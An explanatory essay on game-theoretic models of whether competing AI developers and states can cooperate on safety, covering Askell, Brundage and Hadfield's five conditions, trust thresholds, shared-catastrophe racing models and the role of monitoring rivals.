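# When AI developers cooperate on safety: the five conditions of Askell, Brundage and Hadfield

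## The five conditions and the reasoning behind them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence compete to release capable systems, and the time and money they spend on making a system safe could go into finishing it sooner. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, used game theory to examine whether such rivals can keep each other to a decent standard of safety. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They argued that competition can lead AI companies to spend less on safety than the companies themselves would prefer, and they named five conditions that make a better outcome more likely: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside.

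A company cooperates, in the narrow sense used here, if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. That includes testing a system's safety and security, studying its likely social effects, and being willing to delay a release or drop a project. A company defects if it lets that investment fall below the acceptable level. Companies that cooperate still compete on products and research.

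### Why the usual incentives may be too weak

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that market forces, liability law and regulation make a drug company bear much of the cost of its own failures. They expect all three to work less well in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex machine learning system is, so they cannot pay less for a dangerous one. Developers and regulators have trouble measuring the danger too. Much of the harm falls on people who neither make nor buy the system. A biased tool for pre-trial risk assessment, for example, hurts the accused rather than the purchaser. A company can pay damages only up to what it owns, so it may give too little weight to a catastrophe. Good regulation needs technical knowledge and speed, and a company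 that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, raises the same worries. It lists harm to third parties as a reason for companies to do too little to reduce risk, and adds that companies that invest heavily in doing so may fall behind those that put speed first.

A recent economic model, from Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), narrows the claim somewhat. In it, one provider licenses a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency pays for the accident. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider, however, may invest too little, because its fees do not capture the full benefit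 of its safety work. The result covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, and the main version of the model has only one provider, so it includes no race between developers. It gives some reason to think that markets can discipline the companies that deploy AI, but much less reason to think they can discipline the companies at issue here, which build the underlying models.

Competition between developers can further reduce their safety work. If coming first is worth more than coming second, one company may trim that work to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then have a reason to trim as well. If all of them do, they end up in roughly the positions they started from but with riskier systems, and each would have preferred that nobody trimmed.

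Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which all parties would gain if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. An older definition, by the social theorist Jon Elster, required that each party do better by defecting regardless of what the others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each do better by defecting given what it expects the others to do. Their definition therefore covers both problems that a change of expectations would solve and problems that it would not.

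### The payoff table

Two companies each choose whether to cooperate. The table gives the payoffs to Company 1, meaning how much it values each outcome.

| | Company 2 cooperates | Company 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 cooperates** | *a* | *b* |
| **Company 1 defects** | *c* | *d* |

Let *p* be the probability, in Company 1's judgment, that Company 2 will cooperate. Company 1 does better to cooperate when

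*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

The left side is the expected value of cooperating and the right side that of defecting. Each of the five conditions moves one term:

- High trust is a high *p*. Companies can raise it by showing what they spend on safety and by committing themselves in public to a standard.
- Shared upside is a high *a*: mutual cooperation is worth a lot.
- Low exposure is a *b* that is not too bad, so that a company loses little if it cooperates and its rival does not. A plain-language summary, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gives the example of lead-free solder. Electronics makers must use it to sell in the European Union, so a maker that complies has little to fear from one that does not.
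- Low advantage is a low *c*. A maker of USB connectors gains almost nothing by departing from the standard, because its connectors would not fit most devices.
- Shared downside is a low *d*: mutual defection is bad for everyone, for instance because one company's accident destroys public trust in the whole industry.

A footnote in the 2019 paper swaps *b* and *c*, so a bigger reward for defecting would become a reason to cooperate. The list and the rule in the main text have them the right way round.

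Ordinary incentives change the payoffs in the same table. Customers who pay extra for safe products raise *a* and *b*, while fines and damages lower *c* and *d*. Some features of the race itself also matter. Askell and colleagues point out that when two companies are nearly level, each has more to gain by cutting corners while the other does not (*c* rises), and each, knowing this, trusts the other less (*p* falls). More generally, trust and payoffs affect each other, and both can improve or worsen as a result. A company that sees its rival's incentives improve has grounds to trust it more, and its own visible cooperation then gives the rival grounds to trust it more in return.

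### How much trust is enough

How much trust a company needs depends on the kind of game, not on the inequality alone. The more hopeful kind is the Stag Hunt, named after a story in Rousseau in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. In the definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, mutual cooperation has the highest payoff (*a*) and cooperating alone has the lowest (*b*). Each player does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. The game thus has two equilibria, or sets of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Everyone prefers the cooperative equilibrium, but a player who aims for it risks cooperating alone.

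Askell and colleagues refer to a minimum level of trust without giving a formula for it. For a Stag Hunt, rearranging their inequality gives one:

trust threshold = (*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)].

The numerator is what a company loses by cooperating with a defector. The denominator adds what it gains by cooperating with a cooperator. The numbers below are also not from the paper and have no empirical basis; they only show how the formula behaves. Let *a* = 10, *b* = −5, *c* = 8 and *d* = 0. The threshold is then 5/7, or 0.71, so a company should cooperate only if it thinks its rival is more than 71% likely to do the same. Shifting one payoff by 2 points in favor of cooperation lowers the threshold as follows.

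| Condition improved | Change | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.71 |
| Shared upside | *a* from 10 to 12 | 0.56 |
| Low advantage | *c* from 8 to 6 | 0.56 |
| Low exposure | *b* from −5 to −3 | 0.60 |
| Shared downside | *d* from 0 to −2 | 0.60 |

When trust is low, which is presumably when help is most needed, low exposure and shared downside are better targets than shared upside and low advantage. In the inequality, *p* multiplies *a* and *c*, while 1 − *p* multiplies *b* and *d*, so a company that expects its rival to defect gives little weight to the rewards of mutual cooperation. If trust is only 0.3, making cooperation worthwhile in this example would require raising *a* by almost 10 points, or *b* by a little over 4.

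The number of rivals matters too. Suppose a single defector is enough to spoil the result, and a company thinks each rival is 90% likely to cooperate, independently of the others. With three rivals, the chance that all of them cooperate is 0.73, just above the threshold of 0.71. With four, it falls to 0.66, and the company should defect even though it trusts each rival as much as before.

### When trust does not help

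All of this assumes a Stag Hunt. In the more famous Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. In the notation above, *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*. If we put the common textbook values *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 5 and *d* = 1 into the inequality, defecting beats cooperating by 1 + *p* (again, a calculation that the 2019 paper does not contain), so no level of trust makes cooperating the better choice. Trust actually increases the temptation to defect, because the gain from defecting rises from 1 if the rival is sure to defect to 2 if the rival is sure to cooperate.

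This is a problem for the claim that trust favors cooperation. In their footnotes, Askell and colleagues make an exception only for "anti-coordination" games, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not one of those, so the exception is too narrow. The inequality shows that more trust strengthens the case for cooperating only if *a* + *d* is greater than *b* + *c*. This is true of every Stag Hunt but only some Prisoner's Dilemmas, and even in those dilemmas, more trust reduces the advantage of defecting without eliminating it.

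Askell and colleagues reply that a real race involves many interactions. Companies then have more to gain from cooperating now, because others may reciprocate, and less to gain from defecting, because others may retaliate. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore have payoffs more like those of a Stag Hunt.

In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) showed that repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. In his example, *a* = 3, *b* = 1, *c* = 4 and *d* = 2, and after each round there is a 0.6 chance of another. Each player either always defects, or cooperates until the other defects, then retaliates. Over the whole run, two retaliators get 7.5 each and two constant defectors get 5 each. When the two types meet, the defector gets 7 and the retaliator 4. This is a Stag Hunt because a player facing a retaliator now does better as a retaliator than as a constant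 defector (7.5 against 7). If the chance of another round is below 0.5, the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Skyrms noted that repetition turns the problem of cooperation into a problem of trust rather than solving it. The more likely the players are to meet again, the less trust they need. By the formula above, when the chance of another round is 0.6, as in his example, each player must think it at least 67% likely that the other is a retaliator. When the chance is 0.9, the figure drops to 11%.

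Experiments support this reasoning fairly well. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played Prisoner's Dilemmas for money, most of them in repeated versions. Subjects cooperated less when they had more to gain from defecting on a cooperator (advantage) or more to lose from cooperating with a defector (exposure). By their seventh repeated game, 49% of subjects cooperated in the first round where the payoffs made mutual cooperation an equilibrium, compared with 14% where they did not.

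But an equilibrium was not enough to secure cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette also calculated the trust threshold, under another name, for each version of the game. In one version, a player needed to think the other only about 5% likely to cooperate, and cooperation was very high. In another, which severely penalized cooperating alone, the threshold was 80%, and cooperation was very low. Mutual cooperation was an equilibrium in both. Laboratory subjects are not companies, but the finding suggests that exposure deserves attention even where everyone would gain from an agreement.

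The argument from repetition may not fully apply to AI. Askell and colleagues observe that if AI advances very rapidly, responsible development may resemble a game played only once. A company that expects to gain a decisive lead has little reason to fear later retaliation.

The kind of game also determines whether one company can lead by example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, letting players move in turn nearly solves a Stag Hunt, because the first player cooperates and the second, having seen this, does best to cooperate too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once in turn, the second player still gains by defecting, so the first foresees this and defects too. Which game the players are in depends on their actual payoffs, which can't be determined from the theory. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), for example, argues that the leading nations in AI would face a Stag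 Hunt if they came to understand the dangers of a race, a conclusion that depends heavily on their coming to understand them.

### Four strategies, and the limits of the argument

Askell and colleagues drew four strategies from the five conditions, and tagged each with the conditions it should improve.

The first strategy is to correct false beliefs, such as that safety risks can be ignored or that companies' interests conflict more than they do. Correcting these errors changes how companies see all four payoffs, and trust also rises if each company knows that the others share its concerns. The second strategy is joint research on safety problems, common benchmarks or shared datasets, within the limits of antitrust law. Solutions that everyone can use reduce exposure and advantage, while work on beneficial applications adds to the shared upside. Knowing who is working on what also makes companies'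 expectations of each other more stable.

The third strategy is to open more of AI development to oversight, for instance by explaining release decisions, admitting outside visitors or paying people to find flaws. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield expect this to increase trust and reduce exposure and advantage. They do not favor complete openness, since some code and data are private and some systems are easy to misuse. They propose that companies open up in steps, so that none has much to gain by backing out at any one stage. The fourth strategy is to add incentives: public praise and criticism, money, legal penalties, or rewards specific to AI such as early access to new computing hardware. They say that incentives, if done well, would help with all five conditions.

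These tags are not much use for choosing between strategies, because nearly every strategy gets nearly every tag. The threshold calculation is a little more useful. Where companies distrust each other, it supports using measures that protect a company that cooperates alone, such as a safety standard every product must meet before sale. Joint projects that add to the shared upside will help more once some trust exists.

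Askell, Brundage and Hadfield assume that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they acknowledge that this may be false. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and face clearer regulation, and some business scholars think that late movers often do better. If so, companies have much less reason to race. The authors also treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They do not believe this but use it as a worst case, and they warn that treating companies this way can help to make it true.

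The table also simplifies how companies behave. In it, cooperation is all or nothing, defection is deliberate, and each company sees exactly what the other is doing. A real company can invest a bit more or a bit less in safety, and it may neglect safety because it failed to see the danger. The reply that repetition can sustain cooperation depends most on the third assumption, since a company cannot retaliate against a breach it never notices. Dal Bó and Fréchette's subjects knew after every round what the other player had chosen. An AI company has no comparable view of its rivals' safety work, and if an agreement is vague, it may not be clear what would count as breaking it.

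## Whether a shared danger is enough to restrain rivals

An AI disaster could ruin both the company that caused it and its competitors. Some theorists conclude that rivals who understand this will hold back for their own sake. Others answer that rivals will race anyway because coming first is worth so much more than coming second.

### What a common disaster does to the payoffs

Shared downside, as Askell and colleagues define it, concerns only *d*, the payoff when both companies defect. But one reckless company may be enough to cause a disaster that also harms the careful one. If each company's expected loss from the disaster is *h* (the probability of the disaster times the size of the loss), the payoffs *b*, *c* and *d* all fall by *h*. Only *a*, the payoff when both companies are careful, is unchanged.

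In the inequality, the drops in *b* and *d* cancel out, because a company with a reckless rival suffers the disaster whatever it does. The remaining drop, in *c*, raises the incentive to cooperate by *p* × *h*, where *p* is the company's trust in its rival. A shared danger therefore works through low advantage, by reducing the reward for being the only defector, and has no effect if the company has no trust in its rival.

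A shared danger can do a lot to restrain rivals who have some trust in each other. In the earlier example (*a* = 10, *b* = −5, *c* = 8, *d* = 0), a danger of *h* = 4 lowers the trust threshold from 0.71 to 0.45. A large enough danger also turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. With the textbook payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, this happens once *h* exceeds 2, and at *h* = 3 the threshold is 0.50. But each further increase in danger lowers the threshold by less. In the first example the threshold is 5/(7 + *h*), so lowering it to 0.10 would take an *h* of 43, more than four times the value of mutual cooperation.

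These figures assume that a second reckless company adds nothing to the danger. If it does add to the danger, *d* falls further than *b*. For example, if mutual defection lowers each company's payoff by 6 instead of 4, the threshold drops to 0.33. The company then has some reason to be careful even if it is certain its rival will race. Much of the dispute is about whether one company's restraint makes anyone safer while its rivals keep racing.

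### The case for self-interested restraint

The usual argument for racing, as *Against racing to AGI* sets it out, treats the race between states as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that it is a Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' premise that the first state to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would gain a decisive military advantage. But a system that could defeat a superpower's forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Racing could also provoke a rival to attack, and could put enormous power in a few hands at home. States that see these dangers would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if they expected others to.

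This is a good argument that mutual restraint is attractive, but it is weaker on how much trust restraint needs. In one of Katzke and Futerman's illustrations, a state thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that its rival will build instead, which it considers just as bad as a catastrophe, so it builds. The state would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that its rival would too.

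Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, derive thresholds for a similar choice. Two states each either pause or race, and a state that wins by racing runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty, their formulas imply that a state should pause if its rival pauses and a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the rival races, pausing is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would be at least 8.9 times as bad. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see a catastrophe as worse, and cite open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not which side of a threshold any government is on.

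Fudenberg and Koh give the most detailed argument about companies. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), they ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government making them. Each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Once it moves above, a disaster may strike at any moment, with a risk that depends on the size of the gap and never falls as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company's profit rises with its own capability (at rate α) and falls with its rival's (at a smaller rate β).

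Under racing, both companies go at full speed forever. Under pacing, a company that is behind races to catch up. If the leader is not too far above the threshold, it slows down or stops until its rival catches up, and the two then advance together at speed *g*. Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value as the actual, changing hazard does. The middle column below uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

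| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but no longer racing |

Each cutoff is the profit growth a company gives up by slowing down. When both companies race instead of pacing, each gains from its own faster progress and loses from its rival's, so its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than that, racing is worth the risk and joint pacing breaks down. A company that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress still reduces its profits. Slowing down against a rival that never does is worthwhile only if the hazard is above that level.

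Between the cutoffs, the companies face something close to a Stag Hunt. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one company is exactly at the threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival is certain to race, the leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit rate by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up and then racing, so it races at once.

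Further calculations with their formulas, whose results are not in the paper, show that this decision is close. If the rival would also slow down once it caught up, the same wait would be worth 0.370. Slowing alone leaves the leader only about 1.5% worse off, so it should try slowing if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will join in. But this depends on the lead being small. If the lead were three times as large, the leader would do slightly better by racing, even if it were certain that the rival would join in, because the rival would take so long to catch up.

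Faster safety progress favors pacing because companies gain less by outrunning safety. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.45, which previously ruled out joint pacing, now rules out a permanent race. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, which on its own would encourage racing, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that in their model this effect never outweighs the reduced gain from outrunning safety. Patience favors pacing when the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, because the worst danger then comes late in the race and an impatient company gives it little weight.

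Self-interest can still leave a great deal of danger. A leader far above the threshold keeps racing because it would lose too much growth and be exposed while waiting for safety to catch up. The companies also count only their own lost profits. At a constant hazard of 0.45 and *g* = 0.5, they race even though doing so carries a 36% chance of disaster in each unit of time (a unit has no calendar length in the model). Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate α, β or the hazard for real companies, so we cannot use their theorem to determine which of the three regions the industry is in.

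### The case that the prize wins

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the risk of a shared disaster, however large, would not restrain a race already under way. In the paper's model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. The first to deploy pays an investment cost *I*. With probability π, the system is safe and the leader wins a prize *V*, while the follower gets little or none of it. Otherwise, a disaster occurs and each player loses *D*.

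*D* appears in both the leader's and the follower's payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. If the follower gets nothing, leading is better than following whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is. This is the *p* = 0 case of the calculation above, because Tan assumes the rival will race.

Suppose *I* = 1, π = 0.8, *D* = 20 and *V* = 5. Deploying first has an expected value of −1, but letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −4, so the player deploys at an expected loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from 1.25 to 6.25. Doubling *D* raises the upper end to 11.25 but does not delay deployment.

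A larger *D* can even speed up the race. If each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, each has an extra incentive to go first, equal to *D* times the perceived difference in safety. Tan calls this incentive the saviour premium.

Tan concludes that a smaller disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. That follows if companies learn from the accident only that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. But warning shots may deter somewhat more than Tan allows, because companies might also learn that their systems are less likely to be safe. That would lower π and, by Tan's formula, raise the prize needed to trigger deployment. In the example, the prize needed rises from 1.25 to 2.5 if π drops to 0.4.

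Tan's remedies reduce the advantage of going first. A regulator could make a company post collateral before deploying and forfeit it if the system lacked an independent safety certificate. A disaster costs each of the two players *D*, so collateral of 2*D* would delay deployment until they expected to gain jointly. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, and expects liability to work best against severe but survivable disasters, where smaller sums would also help. The other remedy is to share the prize, for instance with a windfall clause that redistributes very large profits from AI. In the example above, giving the follower about 44% of the prize would delay deployment as long as the full collateral would.

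*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a third way to close the suicide region, which is to have an intermediary help AI labs pool computing power and data. The intermediary would charge a fee large enough to cover the added risk of catastrophe from the labs' faster joint progress.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon from the research organization RAND, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. By Tan's account, it finds that cooperation can be stable if the harm from an AI that doesn't act as its makers intended exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the players in the RAND study are deciding whether to start racing, while Tan's already expect each other to race. The two results are therefore compatible, and cooperation depends a good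 deal on whether companies still believe their rivals might stop.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Fudenberg and Koh's model omits this choice because safety advances at the same rate whatever the companies do. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more companies, more of it goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic if it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe also hits companies that stay out, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

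This resembles Tan's reasoning, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by a single company. If one company can credibly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a scenario with three labs to estimate how much of the racing is due to the prize and how much to companies ignoring the harm they do to others. Racing takes the labs through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the prize were awarded by lot, so that speed earned nothing, labs acting separately would take 55 months and the chance would fall to 12%. A common rule set to maximize the labs' joint payoff would lower it to 6%. If speed still helped win the prize but each lab counted all the harm that its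 own research did, the chance would be 33%. Averaging over the order in which the two causes are removed, Gan attributes about 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule to the prize.

This is weak evidence about real labs. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose how strongly the prize attracts the labs so that they would race at the assumed speed. The exercise does show that if delay reduces danger as much as the scenario assumes, impatience and disregard for others are not enough to explain such a fast race.

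### The assumptions behind the disagreement

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause is reversible. A leader that slows down and finds that its rival will not follow speeds up again, so it loses little by trying. In Tan's model, the first deployment ends the game, so a player that waits too long loses for good. A series of ever better AI systems, each earning money for a while, looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, while Tan's would fit a race that a single system decided permanently.

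The same difference, whether the race has a finish line, helps to explain a disagreement about close races. Askell and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues think that rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a developer with a small lead loses little by slowing down. A narrow leader can lose everything by slowing down briefly if there is a finish line, but otherwise it gives up only a small lead.

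The size of the runner-up's share matters at least as much. Tan assumes it is close to zero, and finds that an equal split would remove the reason to go first. In Gan's scenario, halving how much arriving early improves the odds of winning cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Fudenberg and Koh include no final prize, and both of their companies keep earning.

Most of these models also assume that everyone knows the risk and agrees on it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies know where the safety threshold is and how the hazard rises above it. Real companies may disagree about both. If the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, a company that estimates the effective hazard at 0.4 will want to race, even if its rival estimates it at 1.2 and thinks a race would be ruinous. People may also knowingly accept a large risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that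 officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Uncertainty about winning can instead encourage restraint. In Roussel and colleagues' model, doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state is less sure of gaining anything by racing.

Finally, Fudenberg and Koh, Tan, and Roussel and colleagues all assume two players. In the earlier example with several rivals, each 90% likely to cooperate, a shared danger of *h* = 4 raises the number of rivals a cooperating company can tolerate from three to seven, but eight would still be too many. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. If each added lab brings its own danger instead of a share of a fixed total, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk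 still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

The number of labs also affects whether restraint spreads. Gan finds that when nearly level labs compete and one slows down a little, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is large enough compared with what each surviving lab keeps anyway. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times what each surviving lab keeps, and with five, more than 15 times. Otherwise the rivals hold their pace or speed up.

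## How much trust and monitoring restraint requires

A company that slows down usually wants its rivals to follow. This works only if the rivals notice and the company thinks they are likely enough to respond. Askell and colleagues hope to meet both needs through openness, expecting that companies will trust each other more and cooperate more easily if they let others see more of their work. Newer models partly support this, but in some of their cases more information makes restraint harder.

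### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the fullest analysis of trust. It models two companies that advance at the same speed until they stop. Unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's slightly later paper on pacing, a company that stops can never restart. While either company is still advancing, a disaster can strike and end both companies' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and each keeps earning from what it has built.

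If each company can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they will not develop the technology past a certain ceiling in any equilibrium. The ceiling is the point where a company racing alone would rather stop, because the extra profit is no longer worth the extra risk. Each company knows that if it stops there, its rival will immediately stop too. This is the best case for openness, because neither company has to fear being the only one to stop.

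If a company stops racing and its rivals are slow to learn of it, the company falls behind in the meantime and is still exposed to a disaster. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium if this delay is long enough, but it may have to be very long. In the main example in *Racing to Ruin*, a race leads to disaster after 1 unit of time on average, and racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 units. Companies in that example need little monitoring if they are sure of each other's rationality.

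Restraint requires more when each company suspects that the other may keep going whatever happens, as a company that did not believe in the danger might. Trust here means the probability that the rival is rational, and so would stop once it learned that its competitor had stopped. The table uses Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to show what a company can expect in the same example, per unit of its current profit.

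| Outcome | Average delay of 2 | Average delay of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| The rival stops now, and the company races until it learns this | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| The company stops now, and the rival races until it learns this | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Both race forever | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The company stops now, and the rival never does | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The companies can stop together at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. With an average delay of 2, these two possibilities produce three regions:

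- **Low trust (below 8.7%).** Neither company ever stops in any equilibrium, and a disaster is certain.
- **Intermediate trust (8.7% to 17.4%).** There is an equilibrium in which rational companies stop together at once, and another in which they race forever. Neither company would stop first.
- **High trust (above 17.4%).** Stopping first is worthwhile against a rival that would otherwise race until it noticed. Two rational companies may still race forever, but the probability of this has an upper limit, which falls quickly as trust rises. At a trust of 50%, it is about 4%.

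These thresholds look surprisingly low. At 17.4% trust, a company stops first even though it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to race on to disaster. It stops because racing would make the disaster certain, and because the example assumes the company is very patient and so places a high value on safe profits far in the future. If the discount rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the thresholds become 19% and 47%. None of these parameters comes from data, so the percentages are little guide to how much trust real companies need.

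### Why faster detection cuts both ways

Shortening the average detection delay from 2 to 0.5 makes it easier to stop first, because the rival follows sooner. The trust needed falls from 17.4% to 7.9%. But the shorter delay makes stopping together harder, because a company that has agreed to stop loses less by racing on briefly to check that its rival has stopped. The trust needed to stop without checking rises from 8.7% to 18.5%.

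In the 2019 paper's terms, faster detection raises *c*, the payoff from defecting while the other cooperates. The threshold for stopping together is the trust threshold from the earlier formula, where defecting means waiting for proof. The company doesn't want to exploit its rival, but if both wait for proof, neither stops.

When trust is about 8.3%, better monitoring first hurts and then helps. If the average detection delay is above 2.3, the companies can stop together. Between 2.3 and 0.56, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile. In this example, companies can lose an agreement this way only if their trust is between roughly 7% and 12% (between 16% and 27% with the higher discount rate). At higher levels of trust, faster detection never leaves racing as the only equilibrium. This exception to the rule that openness helps therefore seems fairly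 narrow.

### When companies can resume

Fudenberg and Koh examine a different kind of delay in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where companies can slow down and speed up again. Each company deploys a new model a fixed time *L* after building it. Its rival first sees the model at deployment, which is also when the model starts to earn profits and create danger.

Both companies begin by pacing, which means developing at the speed of safety progress, *g*. Each continues as long as its rival's deployed models are consistent with pacing, and races if they are not. A company that cheats can develop at full speed for a time *L* before its rival sees any sign of it, which gives it a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap, since neither company can exceed full speed.

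Whether this temptation breaks the agreement depends on the hazard. If the hazard is below the lower of the two cutoffs in the earlier table, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. At intermediate risk, when the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. For the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5), with a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, their formula gives these limits on the lag.

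| Hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing | Cheat's lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

A company at full speed would raise its profits by about 70% in 0.27 units of time if its rival stood still. So the companies can tolerate a fair amount of secrecy at moderate risk, but almost none near the lower cutoff.

In this model, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder to sustain, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in companies could shorten it. But racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, so monitoring can protect an agreement to pace only if the companies expect each other to keep it.

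Reversibility may not be the only reason the two papers differ. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection does harm only when stopping is permanent and a company suspects that its rival will never stop. The September model includes neither condition. Still, permanence gives a company a strong reason to want proof before it acts. Fudenberg and Koh defend the assumption of permanence by arguing that rebuilding teams and infrastructure may cost too much. That seems plausible for a company that closes a research program, but much less so for one that delays a training run by a few weeks.

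### Knowing a rival's capabilities

An older objection to openness concerns how rivals react to learning how close the race is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models teams that each have a random capability between 0 and μ and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's enmity is how much it minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

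Their formulas give the following chances of disaster with two teams.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are always safest when they do not know even their own capability, but few real companies could be that ignorant, so the more useful comparison is between the last two columns. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, however strong both are. Sharing this information therefore raises the risk when enmity is high and capability matters more than cutting corners, and lowers it when enmity is lower and cutting corners matters more.

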